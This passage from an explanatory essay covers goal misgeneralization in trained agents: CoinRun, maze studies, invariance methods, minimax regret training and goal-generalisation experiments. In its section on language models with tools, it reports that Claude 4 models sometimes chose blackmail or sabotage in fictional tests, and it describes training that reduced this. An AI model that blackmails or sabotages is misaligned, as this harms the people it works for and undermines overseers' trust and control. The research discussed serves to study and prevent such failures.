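Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2%, an agent has very little incentive to pursue the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55% of the changed levels, it misses the reward in only 0.9% of all levels.

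Small changes of position worked less well in a second game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and used a larger region for each successive agent. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The two games differ in other ways, so the size of the changes may not fully explain the difference in results.

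### Reward in place of a label

For an agent that learns from reward, the closest counterpart to a label is the reward, and the features are the observations that predict it. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns a reward wherever the coin is, so the coin is the invariant feature. The wall at the end of the level is spurious because it predicts reward only when the coin is next to it.

It is more useful to count each setting of the level generator as one environment than to count each level, where a setting is a rule such as "coin at the end" or "coin anywhere". The agent's 100,000 training levels had different layouts, but the wall had the same relation to reward in all of them, so they could not rule out that the reward followed the wall. Two settings are enough, in principle, to show that the reward follows the coin.

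Training environments can fail to separate several spurious features from one another. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its estimate peaked at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Apparently the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and no training level had separated the two.

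Other features don't fit either category. In a third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting every key when keys were plentiful, although half the keys were useless. A key helps cause the reward, but how much it helps depends on how scarce keys are.

In one respect, CoinRun is closer to the regression model for ISR than to the Gaussian classification model. The agent can see the coin, and going to it is the best policy in every level, so the wall adds no useful information. If every coin position had some chance of appearing in training, a perfect optimizer of the pooled average reward would learn to fetch the coin. Real training is imperfect, so agents can still fail when the coin is moved in only a small share of training levels.

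### A short list of parameters

A level generator varies the parameters that its designer wrote into it, so the shifts between environments are structured, with one hidden factor per parameter. A few well-chosen settings can expose all of these factors. Designers can also change one parameter while holding the others exactly fixed, which someone comparing hospitals cannot do. Six settings would be enough to give 20 parameters the overlapping on-off patterns that Lee and colleagues require.

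Problems arise from the features that designers don't think to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant may keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, when she would prefer a video call. Nobody chose to keep pandemics out of the training data, and Shah and colleagues point out that there are always many such fixed features, including the absence of a major world war.

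They also found a failure in an existing agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. The designers had varied whether the partner was present, but not whether it was competent.

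A language model failed in a similar way without being trained by reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknown variables. Gopher then correctly asked for the missing values when an expression had one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was. A feature that is fixed in the examples therefore doesn't always lead to failure, since Gopher handled two of the three new cases correctly.

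When two features always appear together in training, the data can't determine which one the agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. A later study of similar mazes, described below, found the opposite. The outcome depends on the network and on how the game draws its objects, and a designer who knew only the training levels could not have predicted it.

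### Pooled levels

The standard way to train on generated levels is *domain randomization*. At each update, the program draws a fresh batch of levels from one fixed distribution, and the algorithm raises the average reward over the batch. This is ERM with reward in place of accuracy. Like the shuffled datasets that Arjovsky and colleagues criticized, it discards the information about which environment each example came from. The generator could easily preserve this information by recording the setting that produced each level as an environment label.

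Some methods do use such labels. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) adapts IRM to reinforcement learning by looking for a representation on which a single policy is optimal in every training domain. The domains must correspond to different interventions on the irrelevant features. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) does the same for agents that learn by copying an expert, replacing the classification loss with a measure of how far the agent's behavior is from the expert's. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might reduce goal misgeneralization.

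All these methods share IRM's basic limitation. If the coin is at the end in every domain, running to the end is optimal in every domain, so the methods can't rule it out. Labels can give rare changes more weight, but they don't help with a feature that never changes.

### Data that depend on the agent

The counting theorems assume that each environment has a fixed distribution, from which the learner can draw unlimited data. But an agent's data depend on its behavior, which changes as it learns. An agent that never goes near the coin collects no evidence about it, even in a level where the designer has moved the coin.

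In one game in Shah and colleagues' paper, the agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The rules were the same, but by destroying the monsters the agent had created a situation that its training had hardly covered. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps reached that situation in training and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

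The shift can also happen during training. In another game, an agent earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back from zero, it drove them extinct and could never recover.

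This causes a further problem for methods that compare averages or covariances. If an agent moves faster in one setting than in another, its observations differ for reasons that have little to do with which features predict reward. The feature the designer wants to keep may then fail a test for exact invariance. The theorem for IFM also requires the random differences between environments to be independent, and they no longer are, because one policy influences them all.

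### Where generated levels resemble random shifts

Level layouts come closest to the random shifts in the theorems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses mazes of 169 cells, where almost every cell independently has a 25% chance of being a wall. When walls vary this way, no fixed combination of them can predict the reward for long. If we treat each level as an environment, even a requirement of d_s + 1 environments is easy to meet, because training runs use far more levels than a maze has cells.

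That kind of variation teaches an agent to find its way through new mazes. It doesn't help the agent distinguish the cheese from the corner where the cheese always lies, because the cheese's position never varies. A generator supplies a lot of noise in some directions and none in others, so the theorem for IFM doesn't apply. The difference between needing d_s + 1 environments and needing two matters a lot for hospitals but hardly matters here, because designers have enough levels but may not have varied the right feature.

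### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how rare the useful variation can be before training fails. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible performance on the true goal by more than a set amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment.

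Their first theorem covers the usual objective of maximizing average reward. It assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that training gets within ε of the best possible average. If α ≤ ε, training might return a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal but falls short of the best average reward in deployment by more than βC. Training can return such a policy because it loses no reward in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a policy that ignores the cheese can be within 0.01 of optimal in training and fail completely when the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely.

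The second theorem replaces average reward with *regret*, the gap between the best reward possible in a level and what the policy earns there. An adversary picks the distribution of levels on which the policy's expected regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimize this regret. Any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal in deployment, whatever the values of α and β. This is because some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has expected regret of at most ε on every distribution.

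Choosing mazes by the lowest reward instead of the highest regret would not work, because the adversary could choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy earns nothing in those mazes, so training would not push the agent to improve in others.

The number of environments doesn't appear in the second theorem, because the adversary can search the whole space of levels. The approach is similar to the min-max algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, but the guarantee doesn't depend on a random sample. The theorem requires training to come within ε of optimal in the worst case, which is much harder than doing so on average. Once training does this, good performance in deployment follows almost immediately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the designer can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. When the agent can't observe everything about the level,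 the bound has an extra term that can be large.

### How rare the useful levels can be

The researchers tested the idea on three maze tasks, with α at 0%, from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%, and measured the reward on distinguishing levels.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
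| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still navigated the mazes competently but pursued the proxy. The 2% share that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train on those. The simpler method, a form of prioritized level replay, can only store levels that the generator produces. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Every regret-based method learned the right goal in the corner task at a share of 1%. With exact regret values, ACCEL did so in all three tasks at every positive share tested.

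A run on the corner task used 200 million steps, in stretches of 128. If each stretch began with a new level, domain randomization at a 1% share trained on about 16,000 levels with the cheese outside the corner and still failed. At a 0.001% share, ACCEL's generator would have produced only about 16 such levels in the whole run. ACCEL succeeded because it could keep those levels, copy them with changes and train on them repeatedly.

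Exact regret is unavailable in most real tasks, because nobody knows the best possible reward. In these experiments, the program computed it by finding shortest paths, and in the task with keys and chests it compared 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. The more practical version estimates the best possible reward as the highest reward that any attempt at that level has earned so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization on keys and chests. High rewards are hard to reach by chance in that task's distinguishing levels, so the estimate probably made those levels look less worthwhile than they were.

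The main methods failed when there were no distinguishing levels. A variant of ACCEL still succeeded, but only because a designer had allowed its edits to move the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents that did well on average failed at particular positions. An average over random positions can hide such failures.

### What agents learn when nothing separates the features

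Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the training data leave the goal ambiguous. Their agents learned to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Twelve agents had one such goal, and 96 had a first goal followed by a second. The study had 298 agents in total, including those that also saw a useless second object in training.

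Each agent then faced every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that had never been training goals. Each of the 276 pairs was a separate test environment with 100 episodes. The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

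Shape usually mattered more than color. Black, which was also the color of the walls, mattered least. Brown and Young model these differences by assuming that training on one object raises the value of others according to their similarity to it. Their fitted similarities imply that, for an agent starting from zero and trained only on a red cross, about 67% of the object's value comes from being a cross and 33% from being red. For a black cross, the split is 87% to 13%.

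Training on two goals in turn resembles training in two environments. If both goals are red but their shapes differ, an invariance method would keep redness and drop the shapes. The agents did this only partly. They valued the shared feature more than if it had appeared only in the second goal, and valued the new shape much less than they would have otherwise, but they kept much of the value they had given to the first shape. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change what an agent preferred, whereas the theorems treat environments as an unordered set.

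Order had a fairly small effect. The full model predicted the preferred object in 88% of cases, compared with 87% for a version that ignored order. A version that used only the last goal was right in 77% of cases, so the earlier training clearly mattered. The results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each agent.

The most useful result for designers is that a model fitted only to agents with one training goal also made good predictions about agents with two. If this holds for larger systems, designers could use inexpensive experiments to find which fixed features an agent is likely to adopt as its goal, and vary those first.

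### Language models with tools they don't need

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. The tests gave the models tools and a chance to misuse them, but nearly all of the environments that had taught the models to avoid harm were ordinary chats without tools. That training had therefore hardly varied whether tools were available.

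Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied and complex instructions. The tools were never useful for the request. A model trained on a mixture that included these environments improved faster on the tests than one trained on simple chats alone. These additions are close to the kind of variation that should help in theory, since they should make no difference to the right behavior. But the tools and instructions changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped. The researchers call the reduction in bad behavior substantial in their introduction, but describe the improvement as small but significant in their results section.

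Other changes to the data had larger effects. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Similar examples that better explained the model's reasons reduced it to about 3%. A dataset a tenth of the size worked equally well, even though in its examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

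When the researchers left out the step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate went back up to 19%, so the drop depended heavily on the quality of the answers and not only on the unfamiliar setting. The theorems don't cover this effect because they assume that a label contains only the right answer, without the reasons for it.

### What a designer could measure

The simplest measurement is the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a suspected proxy require different actions, multiplied by the score lost by following the proxy in those levels. In CoinRun at 2%, the share was 0.9%. If the product is smaller than the usual gap between a trained agent's score and the best possible score, the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies and the proxy may survive.

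This works only for proxies that someone has thought of. For the rest, Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of fixed training features cause failures when they change at test time. A designer could list many such features, change a random sample one at a time, and count the failures. Each test needs a baseline like the one for accidental coins, and a check that the agent is still competent, because an agent that gets stuck has a different problem. The passable wall in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

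A designer could also check how many directions the training settings cover by running one frozen policy in every setting, averaging the network's features at the moments just before a reward, and computing the eigenvalues of the environment-difference matrix F. Freezing the policy would prevent changes in the agent's behavior from being mistaken for changes in the environment. The designer could then change something that training did not vary, such as the color of the coin, and see whether the features move in a direction that the training settings already covered. If they don't, training has provided no evidence about whether the agent can safely rely on that direction.

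A designer could test whether environment labels are worth keeping by running an invariance method twice, once with the real labels and once with random ones. Half of the levels could come from a setting where the coin never moves and half from one where it moves 10% of the time.
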